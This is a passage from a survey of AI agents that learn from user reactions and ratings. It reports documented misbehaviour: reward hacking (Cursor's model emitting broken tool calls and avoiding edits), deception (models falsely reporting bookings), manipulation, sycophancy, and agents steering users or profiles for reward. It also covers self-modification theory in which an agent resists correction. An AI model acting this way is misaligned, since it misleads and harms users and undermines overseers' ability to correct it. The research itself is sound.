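| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7 |
| Hermes Agent | 356 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0 |
| Claude Code | 252 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7 |
| Codex | 129 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0 |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw succeeded about equally often, but OpenClaw used nearly ten times as many tokens at the start. GenericAgent used 68% fewer tokens by the third repetition, 52% fewer on the first variant and 30% fewer on the second, so a lot of what it had learned applied only to the exact task. OpenClaw's average token use fell by 41% over the three repetitions, but its use on a typical task hardly changed, so a few tasks that used many tokens must account for most of the fall. After three unrelated tasks, it typically needed 22.2% more tokens for a variant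 than for the original. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenClaw sometimes memorised the answer instead of learning how to do the task.

Hermes saved 36% by the third repetition. Its low success rate is partly due to a 15-minute time limit, which also applied to Claude Code and Codex but not to the other two.

Rewarding a trade assistant for using fewer tokens requires no answer key, but it would favour invoicing a buyer from memory over searching the sent mail for the quoted price. Using fewer tokens indicates improvement only if the work is still correct, and checking that requires an answer key.

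### A model as the judge

For open-ended work such as writing to buyers, designers often use an LLM judge. Zhang and colleagues used one to evaluate EvoAgent. They had GPT-5.2 answer the last message in each of 172 cases from scripted conversations about foreign trade, once by itself and once inside EvoAgent. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

| | GPT-5.2 alone | GPT-5.2 with EvoAgent |
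|---|---|---|
| Professionalism | 2.703 | 4.762 |
| Accuracy | 2.907 | 4.238 |
| Completeness | 4.331 | 4.215 |
| Practicality | 3.744 | 4.709 |
| Language quality | 4.052 | 4.779 |
| Average | 3.547 | 4.541 |

The average is 28% higher with EvoAgent, but Zhang and colleagues list several reasons not to credit this to self-improvement. GPT-5.2 by itself received only the last message, whereas EvoAgent could also use the earlier conversation, the profile, the memory and the skills. If the last message asked for "the same offer for Chile", GPT-5.2 by itself had no record of the earlier offer. The experiment also didn't follow the assistant over successive sessions, and each case ran only once per condition.

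GPT-5.2 was also the judge, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings. It had written both answers, so a general bias towards its own style wouldn't clearly favour either. Errors shared by the writer and the judge seem the greater danger. If GPT-5.2 has the wrong information about which certificate Chilean customs require, it will probably make the mistake in the answer and miss it when judging. A high accuracy score then means only that the answer matches the information the model already had.

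EvoAgent lowered the scores of two other models, GPT-4.1 by about 13% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by about 15%. Each judged its own answers, so the sizes of these drops aren't comparable with each other or with GPT-5.2's gain.

Zhang and colleagues have since changed their evaluation scripts to require a separate judge and include a comparison model given the same conversation and profile. They have not yet published results from the new scripts. They also propose testing the agent with no stored files, then adding the profile, the memory and the skills one at a time, which would come much closer to measuring self-improvement.

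### When the judge's score becomes the reward

A biased judge does more damage as a source of reward than in a one-off evaluation, because the agent learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. Suppose the assistant answers half of all customs questions by naming a certificate without checking the official list, and is right 70% of the time. For the other half, it checks the list and is always right, but words its answers more cautiously. The judge can't verify the certificate and gives the confident answers 4.8 and the cautious ones 4.2. If the assistant learns to skip the check and answer confidently every time, its average score rises from 4.5 to 4.8 while its accuracy falls from 85% to 70%.

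The problem also occurs in practice. In a study by Xiong and colleagues, a driving agent did worse with memories that an LLM judge had selected than with no new memories.

Another substitute for an answer key is self-consistency. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns a reward if it agrees with the most common one. This helps if the most common answer is right. But suppose the model gives the wrong tariff code for floor tiles in 60% of its attempts and the right one in 40%. Training it to agree with the majority can raise the average reward from 0.6 to 1 while accuracy falls from 40% to zero. The same can happen without any training if the assistant saves the wrong code in a note, then reads and repeats it in later attempts.

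A separate judge with access to the price list or the customs schedule would avoid some of these errors. Parts of the job may not need a judge, because the currency of a quotation, its arithmetic, the tariff rate and the list of customs papers usually have correct answers that ordinary code can check. A test against the price list would have caught the needless 5% discount for the Munich buyer, though it would also have flagged the genuine one for Hamburg. Such tests can't check whether an email will persuade a buyer, or whether the exporter would want to send it.

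## Rewards read from what users say and do

The exporter shows whether a draft was worth sending by sending it, correcting it or ignoring it. Several recent systems treat such reactions as implicit feedback, which is evidence of satisfaction drawn from what people say and do rather than from ratings. The draft gets a negative reward if the exporter replies "no, in euros" or rephrases the request, and a positive one if the exporter replies "thanks, sent it" or makes a purchase.

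Reading rewards from what users say and do fits a Markov decision process, because a reward may depend on the next state, which in EvoAgent's tuple includes the exporter's reply. Almost every action thus yields evidence about its reward without an answer key. The difficulty is finding a rule that converts a reply into the right reward.

### From a reply to a training signal

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, train the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people use it. The procedure has four steps:

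1. The agent acts, and the software waits for the next message from the user or the result of a tool call.
2. A judge model reads the action and what followed, and votes +1, −1 or 0. If it votes several times, the majority becomes the reward. This is the evaluative signal.
3. The judge also decides whether the reply contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. This is the directive signal.
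4. After every 16 samples, the software updates the model's weights using both signals.

The evaluative signal makes everything in the agent's message more or less likely, while the directive signal adjusts tokens individually. For the directive signal, the software adds the hint to the original prompt and has the model score its old message again. It then trains the model to behave without the hint as it does when the hint is present.

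Suppose the assistant quoted a German buyer in dollars and the hint is "use euros for German buyers". Where the draft names the currency, the hint raises the model's probability for euros from 0.4 to 0.95 and lowers its probability for dollars from 0.6 to 0.05. The method limits the change in log-probability to between −1 and 1, then multiplies it by the original probability. For euros this gives 0.4 × ln(0.95/0.4) ≈ 0.35. For dollars the log-probability falls by about 2.5, so the limit applies and the result is 0.6 × (−1) = −0.6. Training therefore makes euros more likely and dollars less likely at that point, whereas a reward of −1 for the whole draft would also have made the greeting and the price less likely.

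To test the method, Wang, Chen and colleagues had a language model play three users. A student wanted homework answers without bold text or numbered lists, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments. No user stated their preference in the opening message. The table shows how many sessions passed, on average over five trials, before the agent's first reply met the preference in three sessions in a row. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems that don't change the model's weights.

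| | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Evaluative only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Directive only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

With a separate model for each user, changing the weights took about as many sessions on average as keeping notes. It was faster for the teaching assistant (11.8 sessions against 14.8 with Cognee) and slightly faster for the teacher (14.0 against 15.0), but slower for the student (19.2 against 13.4 with Mem0). Changing the weights was clearly faster on average only when the users shared a model. Their preferences concerned different jobs and didn't conflict, which probably helped. It would be harder for one model to serve two exporters who disagree about how long emails should be.

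Much of this would also work for an agent that updates only files. The agent could use the judge's score to update a skill's success rate, which always stays at 1.0 in EvoAgent's release, or the value that Memento learns for a retrieved case. It could save the hint as a note, with the exporter's own words beside it as evidence. Only the training on token probabilities would not apply. OpenClaw-RL offers little guidance on writing good notes, because its training data excludes requests in which an agent organises its memory.

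In OpenClaw-RL, a misread reply shifts some probabilities slightly, and nobody can find the change afterwards. If the agent stores the misreading in a file instead, it may read that sentence in every later session, but the exporter can open the file and delete the sentence.

### Purchases and complaints

In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from real customers of the Chinese retailer JD.com. Their method, LOFA, also changes the model's weights. It learns from purchases first and conversation second.

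The first stage uses about 7,000 sessions that ended in a purchase. The agent reranks the available products, and its reward depends on where it places the one the customer bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, and 0 below tenth. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

For the second stage, a language model read what customers wrote after each recommendation and sorted it into five types. Four were used in training: explicit criticism, requirements the agent could have worked out, plain rejection, and comparisons between products. The fifth, changing the subject or giving up, was too uninformative to keep. As in OpenClaw-RL, the agent then learned to answer as it would have if it had seen the customer's reaction first.

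| Trained on | Bought product ranked first (%) | Complaint resolved, according to a judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.8 | 54.7 |
| Purchases | 41.1 | 56.8 |
| Conversation | 27.8 | 60.1 |
| Purchases, then conversation | 42.1 | 60.2 |

Each kind of feedback mainly improved what it measured. The first column is stronger evidence because the log records purchases directly. The second depends on DeepSeek-V3.2, which had also sorted the complaints. About two-thirds of the conversational examples were requirements that the agent "could have" inferred, which is an easy judgement to make in hindsight.

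One of the paper's examples is a reason to be cautious about the judge's verdicts. A customer wanted outfits that could arrive the same day, and the deployed agent listed sets that would arrive the next day. The trained agent recommended sets from two of the same brands and said they qualified for fast delivery. The judge marked the complaint as resolved, although nothing in the example shows that the clothes would have arrived in time.

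### The next turn as credit for the last one

Users' reactions can also help identify which part of a long conversation deserves credit, which verified outcomes leave open. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained customer-service agents with a method called FACA. It treats everything the agent does between two user messages as one segment and scores the segment by the message that follows. The segment scores +1 if the user confirms, closes the conversation or supplies information the agent asked for, 0 if the reply is vague, and −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or changes their mind.

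The agent attempts each task several times. For attempt k and segment q, the training signal is

A = A_outcome(k) + 0.5 × A_reaction(k, q)

The first term compares the attempt's verified result with those of the other attempts, and the second compares the reactions at the same point in each conversation. Both subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation. If four attempts all fail, the outcome term is 0 for each, so outcomes alone would provide no training signal. But if the reactions to the second segment were +1, +1, −1 and −1, the complete signals for that segment would be 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. In training, all attempts had the same outcome in 39% of the groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one.

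Over nine sets of tasks and three training runs, FACA raised average success from 34.7% to 40.6% with an 8-billion-weight model and from 42.5% to 52.7% with a 14-billion-weight one. A smaller experiment, with one run per condition, tested whether the content of the reactions mattered:

| Reaction credit | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7 |
| Matched to the preceding segment | 39.4 |
| Shifted by one segment | 33.9 |
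| Randomly positive or negative | 32.7 |
| Reversed | 15.1 |

The gains were largest in telecom support, where the larger model rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on one set of tasks. Customers there operate their own phones and report what happened, so their next message often contains the result of the agent's instruction. On one set of retail tasks, the smaller model fell from 52.2% to 43.8%.

A trade assistant couldn't use FACA directly. FACA relies on private labels that the simulated user attaches to each message, so it doesn't have to interpret the user's words. It also needs several attempts at the same conversation, but the exporter has each conversation only once.

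### When a small model improved, and when it decayed

These studies measure improvement over a limited period of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed models for up to a year. The model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights, worked on 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of added weights. Most of the 127 runs used WebShop, a simulated shop, with a regular test scored from 0 to 100.

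When the judge knew the true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score reached 55 on day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Letting the model read the user's reaction before judging itself didn't prevent the decline, and over a year the score in these runs fell to an average of 5. Almost all the model learned was to complete a purchase within the 15 steps allowed, and in the runs that collapsed, it had stopped buying.

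Kongsilp then moved the judging to a separate model, which read only the user's request and reaction and did not change during a run. The first version of this judge worked fairly well with users who reacted bluntly. Four of five runs were between 34 and 59 on day 14, after learning from at most seven attempts each.

After an attempt that ended without a purchase, half of the more realistic users gave up politely. One wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the second version of the reader gave that reaction the top score. Three of five runs learned from such thanks on the first night, scored between 0 and 3 the next day, and never recovered.

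A rough calculation suggests why this happened so quickly. At the start, the model bought nothing in about 81% of test tasks, so thirty attempts would produce about 24 failures, including about 12 polite exits. The second version counted 15.8% of polite exits and complaints as successes, which would give the model about two false lessons on the first night, when it has few others.

The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. This cut the error to 1.0%, or about one false lesson in every eight first nights. Four of five runs were between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from a single polite exit on the first night. The improvement in reading is partly due to preparation for the test, because the instructions for labelling the new reader's training data included an example almost identical to the message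 the old one had misread.

Even the four good runs declined, to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, though at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 with the true outcome. Having so few lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp hasn't tested this by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since all runs start at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a separate reader learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28,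 and that run had never learned from anything.

An agent with fixed weights wouldn't forget how to buy in this way. But it can save a failed attempt as a successful case, and Xiong and colleagues' agents repeated the mistakes in their stored records. The first weeks are the risky period for files too, because the agent has few notes then, and one false note out of three is a large share of what it relies on.

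### What must be true for a reaction to reveal a reward

All these systems rely on a model or a fixed list to interpret reactions. Interaction-grounded learning asks when an agent could work out the interpretation for itself. The true reward is hidden, and the agent sees only feedback that depends on it in an unknown way. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extend the theory from single decisions to MDPs, and allow different users to express the same satisfaction differently. The hidden reward is 0 or 1 and comes at the end of an episode. Their proof needs three main assumptions about it:

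- **The feedback depends on the actions only through the reward.** Given the user, the final state and the true reward, it makes no difference what the agent did to earn that reward.
- **The feedback is decodable.** Some function, within a class the agent can search, recovers the true reward exactly from the user, the final state and the feedback.
- **Success is rare but achievable.** In a final state where the choice matters, a random action fails more often than it succeeds, and at least one action does much better than the rest. Where all actions are equally good, the designer must know their reward in advance.

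The third assumption lets the agent tell approval from disapproval. Suppose the assistant chooses at random among five layouts for a quotation. One satisfies the exporter with probability 0.9 and the other four with probability 0.1 each, so the probabilities add up to 1.3. The good layout then accounts for 0.9/1.3, or 69%, of the satisfying quotations. Each bad layout accounts for 0.9/3.7, or 24%, of the unsatisfying ones, and the good layout for 3%. If "Hm." mostly follows one particular layout and "Fine." follows the other four about equally, then "Hm." means this exporter approves.

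In a simulation with these probabilities, the context reversed the meaning of the feedback in 30% of episodes. After 40,000 episodes of learning, the average reward was close to 0.70, out of a possible 0.729. On a set of restaurant and film bookings, it reached 0.95 out of 1.

The method guarantees that regret, the total reward lost compared with the best policy, grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T episodes. The loss per episode shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. The exporter would need 16 years of sessions to halve the loss per episode reached after one year. The method also has to try actions at random, which is acceptable for layouts but not for customs declarations. The third assumption fails if nearly every draft is good enough, because random drafts then mostly succeed. The approach also takes the user's preferences as given, although an agent may change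 them.

### Silence

If users sometimes stay silent after good work and sometimes after bad, no function can recover the reward exactly from their silence. Designers have to choose a reading, and they choose differently:

| | No reply | A new request without comment | A request for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL | No score | +1 or 0 | −1 |
| LOFA | Rejection, if the customer also buys nothing | Discarded | A correction to learn from |
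| Kongsilp's third reader | Nothing learned | Nothing learned | The attempt failed |

A code-completion experiment in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* is even stricter. It records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. That is reasonable for someone who is typing, but an exporter who reads a draft and then goes to lunch hasn't rejected it.

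Reading silence as approval is no safer. When the assistant took an unnecessary 5% off the Munich quotation, the exporter sent it without comment, so a rule that rewards sent drafts would have rewarded the assistant for losing the exporter €480. Ignoring silence avoids both errors but leaves fewer lessons, and performance in Kongsilp's runs declined when there were few lessons.

### Thanks and thumbs

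Thanks are weaker evidence that a draft is right when users also give them out of courtesy. Suppose the assistant gets 70% of its drafts right, and the exporter says thanks after 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. A thanked draft is then right with probability 0.56/(0.56 + 0.15), or about 79%, only a little higher than the 70% expected without any reaction.

The agent's manner can make thanks a less reliable signal. If it learns to add a warm apology for any mistakes to each draft, and the exporter then says thanks after 80% of wrong drafts as well as 80% of right ones, the share of thanked drafts rises from 71% to 80%. Accuracy hasn't changed, and thanks no longer show whether a draft is right. This breaks the first assumption of interaction-grounded learning, because the feedback depends on the agent's behaviour as well as the quality of the result. Interpreting reactions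 better can't fully solve the problem either. The large model that labelled reactions for Kongsilp's third reader mistook half of the sarcastic ones and half of the politely unhappy ones for approval.

Asking users for ratings doesn't remove the bias. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

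The usual checks didn't stop the release. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and didn't begin to withdraw the update until days after release. Measuring whether users are pleased can't reveal that a model pleases them too much. OpenAI also saw cases in which a user's stored memory made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

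### Harm that comes later, and work the user cannot judge

A user may be sincerely pleased with a result and regret it a month later. The exporter thanks the assistant for a set of customs papers, the judge records +1, and three weeks later Chilean customs hold the shipment because a certificate is missing. By then the assistant may have reused the same skill nine times. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

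Kongsilp suggests learning from later actions such as returns, cancellations and repeated requests, since "a polite give-up is simply no purchase". For the trade assistant, this would mean treating Monday's +1 as provisional and recording which skill produced which document, so that a held shipment could lower that skill's success rate. The delay is then a practical problem, which an MDP can handle if the state includes the shipments still under way.

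Waiting doesn't help if the user never learns that the agent failed. Kongsilp tested this on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which the customer sees the conversation but not the company's database. The third reader interpreted the customers correctly, and their thanks were sincere, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted had failed. When a model with 1.7 billion weights learned from reactions, its success rate on airline tasks fell from 25% to 2% in 30 days, while in runs that learned from true outcomes it rose from 28% to 35%. The runs that learned from true outcomes also got worse at other kinds of task, so learning from reactions doesn't explain every decline in the experiment.

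Before any training, airline customers gave clear approval after 30% of the failed tasks and only 6% of the successful ones. One reason may be that the agent should refuse some requests, and few people thank an agent for refusing. Rewarding approval in such a setting teaches the agent to grant requests even when it should refuse. FACA worked for related tasks partly because it kept verified outcomes as the main reward and used users' reactions only to adjust it.

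The exporter's feedback is probably a reliable guide to only some parts of a job. The exporter can judge the tone of an email, the language and usually the price, so a correction to any of these is worth saving as a note. But the exporter relies on the assistant for tariff codes and certificates, so a "perfect, thanks" is no evidence that the code is right.

### A coding agent trained on live reactions

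Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published the most detailed public account of this kind of learning in a product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of real use, converts the reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result for regressions and releases it. In a comparison between groups of users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

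Whether an edit survives is a better measure than whether the programmer says thanks, because keeping bad code has a cost. But the model still found two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work:

- The software at first discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. On tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to produce a broken call, so the failure never counted. Cursor now treats broken calls as negative examples.
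- Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and code it hadn't written couldn't earn a penalty. The model began to ask clarifying questions in place of risky edits. Left alone, the rate of editing would have dropped sharply, so Cursor changed the reward.

The second exploit is hard to recognise in a single conversation, because asking is often the right choice. Acceptance rates are ambiguous in the same way. An earlier Cursor model for code completion made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. If that increase is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Giving users the same help with fewer interruptions is an improvement, but a model could also raise its acceptance rate by offering only the most obvious completions.

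Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating when its users are real than in a simulated test, and that each exploit works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. Both exploits arose because the reward failed to capture this, and Cursor caught the second by monitoring how often the model edited code across a very large number of conversations. A trade assistant with one exporter and three sessions a week has too few conversations to monitor this way. If it began to ask questions where it used to write drafts, the exporter could put the change down to a run of unclear requests.

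## When the agent can change the user or profile that sets its reward

Cursor's model found ways around its reward, but it left the programmers' wishes as they were. A personal assistant has a further option, because it talks every week to the person whose satisfaction counts and also writes the file that describes that person. The argument for worrying about this has three premises:

1. The agent's reward depends on what the user wants, or on what the stored profile lists as the user's wants.
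2. The agent's actions can change both.
3. Training, or whatever else selects the agent's behaviour, favours actions that bring more reward, however they bring it.

The agent can therefore gain reward by serving the user better, by changing the user so that the same work pleases them more, or by editing the profile so that the same work matches it better. The third premise, that reward selects the agent's behaviour, doesn't hold for EvoAgent, which computes no reward. It does hold for a model that trains on users' reactions, and to some extent for an agent that keeps notes on which actions earned good ratings.

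Editing the profile and changing the user need different safeguards. Suppose a judge scores the trade assistant's drafts by how well they suit the profile, and the assistant adds the line "prefers a quick deal to thorough advice". If the exporter has never had that preference, anyone can discover the error by asking them and fix it by deleting the line. Now suppose the assistant praises fast sales for weeks, until the exporter does prefer them, and then adds the line. The line is true, so the exporter will confirm it, and a reward for an accurate profile, such as RLPA's, is given in full. Deleting the line wouldn't restore the exporter's old preference.

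### Whose preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to users who change. Its dynamic-reward MDP is a tuple (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ). Each θ in Θ is a possible "cognitive state" of the user, meaning the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the user rates an outcome. The transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) lets one action change both the situation and the user, and the reward function R_θ can give the same event different scores before and after the user changes.

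Adding θ to the state would make the process Markov again, just as adding the memory did. But Carroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle which preferences the agent should satisfy. To add up rewards over ten sessions, a designer has to decide whether to score the seventh session by the preferences the user had at the start, has that day, or will have at the end. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every θ that can occur.

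Suppose the exporter values thorough advice at 3 per session and quick deals at 1. The assistant can nudge the exporter by pushing quick deals from the first session. After that session, the exporter values quick deals at 4 and thorough advice still at 3. The totals over ten sessions depend on whose preferences count:

| Preferences that count | Nudge and offer quick deals | Give thorough advice |
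|---|---|---|
| Those at the start | 10 × 1 = 10 | 30 |
| Those held in each session | 1 + 9 × 4 = 37 | 30 |
| Those at the end | 10 × 4 = 40 | 30 |

The later preferences favour nudging by 40 to 30, and the original ones oppose it by 30 to 10.

Designers often make this choice without noticing. In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, a recommender system that learns from clicks uses the preferences the user holds at each moment. Ordinary training on human ratings comes closest to using the final preferences, because the rater looks back on a finished answer. Learning a reward function once and then optimising it can amount to using the initial preferences. By the same reasoning, OpenClaw-RL uses the preferences held at each moment, because it scores each action by the user's next message, and a profile that nobody updates after the first conversation uses the initial ones.

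The top row can hold a user to preferences they no longer have, even though it looks safest. An exporter who prefers quick deals at the start because cash is short would still get them two years later, when they have savings and want lasting customers. In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If Bob already is one when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by those preferences keeps showing him conspiracies and draws him back if he loses interest. Original preferences can also lead to a life the person comes to hate. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he dislikes the life once he is living it.

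We can't tell from the numbers which kind of influence is acceptable. Suppose the exporter values fast dispatch at 3 and careful customs papers at 1. The assistant explains how shipments get held at customs, and the exporter then values careful papers at 4. The table would be the same, yet most people would call this good advice. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that a different story about the same mathematical structure can make the influence seem desirable. The difficulty remains even if the system knows every possible set of preferences exactly, as their analysis assumes.

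They compare eight objectives, and each either allows undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be useful. ParetoUD, one of the cautious ones, accepts a policy only if every set of preferences that could arise rates it at least as highly as having no active system. From these it picks a policy that no other accepted policy beats under one set of preferences without doing worse under another. Suppose both sets of preferences value the exporter's unaided work at 2 per session, or 20 in total. Ten sessions of quick deals fail the test, because the original preferences rate them at 10. Five sessions of quick deals and five of thorough advice would pass, with 20 by the original preferences and 35 by the later ones. The test protects the exporter less if they would do badly alone. If their unaided work were worth only 0.5 per session, even ten sessions of quick deals would pass.

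### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

An older theory deals with agents that can change their own goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, give an agent actions with two parts: something it does in the world, and the utility function it will use from the next step on. A utility function here scores each history between 0 and 1. They compare three ways of evaluating a plan:

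- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then. Its best plan is to adopt a function that always returns 1. The plan is worth 1/(1 − γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9, whatever happens in the world.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its current function but predicts its future actions as if a rewrite wouldn't affect them. It is indifferent between harmless and ruinous rewrites, so it may make a ruinous one by accident.
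- A **realistic** agent uses its current function and takes into account that a rewritten version of itself would act differently. If its first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original function.

To be safe, the agent has to foresee the consequences of modifying itself and judge the future by its current utility function. In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, but a realistic one wouldn't, because its future self would then stop trying to win at chess.

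If a judge scores drafts against the profile, the profile is part of the assistant's utility function. If the judge always reads the latest version, this is the hedonistic case, and the assistant would score highest by adding the entry "satisfied with any draft". A realistic agent wouldn't write that, because the entry would lead to worse drafts as measured by today's profile.

The same condition causes trouble when the current function is wrong. Everitt and colleagues note that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function. If the function is supposed to change as the agent learns, the agent will prefer to stop learning. Suppose the profile contains the false rule about 5% discounts for German buyers. Judged by that profile, future quotations would be worse without the rule, so the assistant would have a reason to keep it. A profile that still needs correcting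 is therefore a poor definition of the agent's goal.

The safety theorem also covers only changes to the utility function, not tampering with the information the function receives. The chess agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins. For a trade assistant, that information includes the exporter's reactions. If its fixed goal is to receive thanks, the assistant never needs to rewrite the goal, because it can nudge the exporter into giving thanks more readily.

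### What models learned from simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' ratings produces such behaviour. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings, and the researchers retrained the model on its best- and worst-rated conversations over several rounds. There were four settings:

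- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, but users couldn't see that. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and those who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
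- **Politics.** The model learned to agree strongly with users' views, however extreme.

The model came closest to altering the user in the advice setting, because it changed what people did, which raised their later ratings. The researchers call this setting unrealistic. In the booking setting, the model misled users about what had happened.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving the others appropriate advice. A stored profile could supply the same clues. Williams and colleagues suggest that a user could even unintentionally train a model to behave harmfully only with that user's profile.

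Neither of the two countermeasures tested was reliable. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying and learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to detect.

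The simulated users were designed to reward harm, so the experiment can't show how often real users would. But developers later ran into milder forms of the problem in products, including OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly improving a chat model in production, reports that models trained to predict thumbs-up ratings were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the models scored flattery highly. They also scored long answers above clarifying questions. The developers kept these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers.

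### Drift through memory alone

An agent with fixed weights can also drift. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave seven leading models a memory of past actions and the feedback each had received, then tested them on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The models chose an action that had earned good feedback but harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memory. The researchers wrote these histories by hand to encourage the harmful action, so the rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

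They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with one model, testing it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating from the customer, who wasn't the one paying for the refund. After that, the agent associated refunds with high ratings. Ten queries are too few to measure the size of the change precisely, but the logs show how a stored rating can change an agent's behaviour much as training would.

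An agent's memory can weaken its safety training even when it contains nothing about ratings. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Adding those strategies to its prompt reduced the share of requests for harmful code that it refused from 99.4% to 54.4%.

### Profiles that make agents agree

The user's opinions can enter the record too. Sycophancy usually means agreeing with something the user has just said. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) studies a delayed form, in which the agent retrieves a belief the user expressed in an earlier conversation and relies on it in a task that calls for evidence.

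*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested different kinds of context using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in overly affirmative answers, such as 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Agreement can also be right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or qualification. They sent 3,298 messages from fictional users to 14 models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone didn't cause the increase. The user's profile still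 added 3.9 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and mathematics separated it from the message.

Agents that write their own notes add another source of error. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Hermes Agent and OpenClaw with 16 models on 1,600 tasks. In each task, a simulated user made a doubtful claim during a first conversation. The test software then deleted the conversation but kept the agent's notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new session. In one case, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right. When the agent was later asked for a decluttering guide for the user's clients, it told the clients to catalogue every item.

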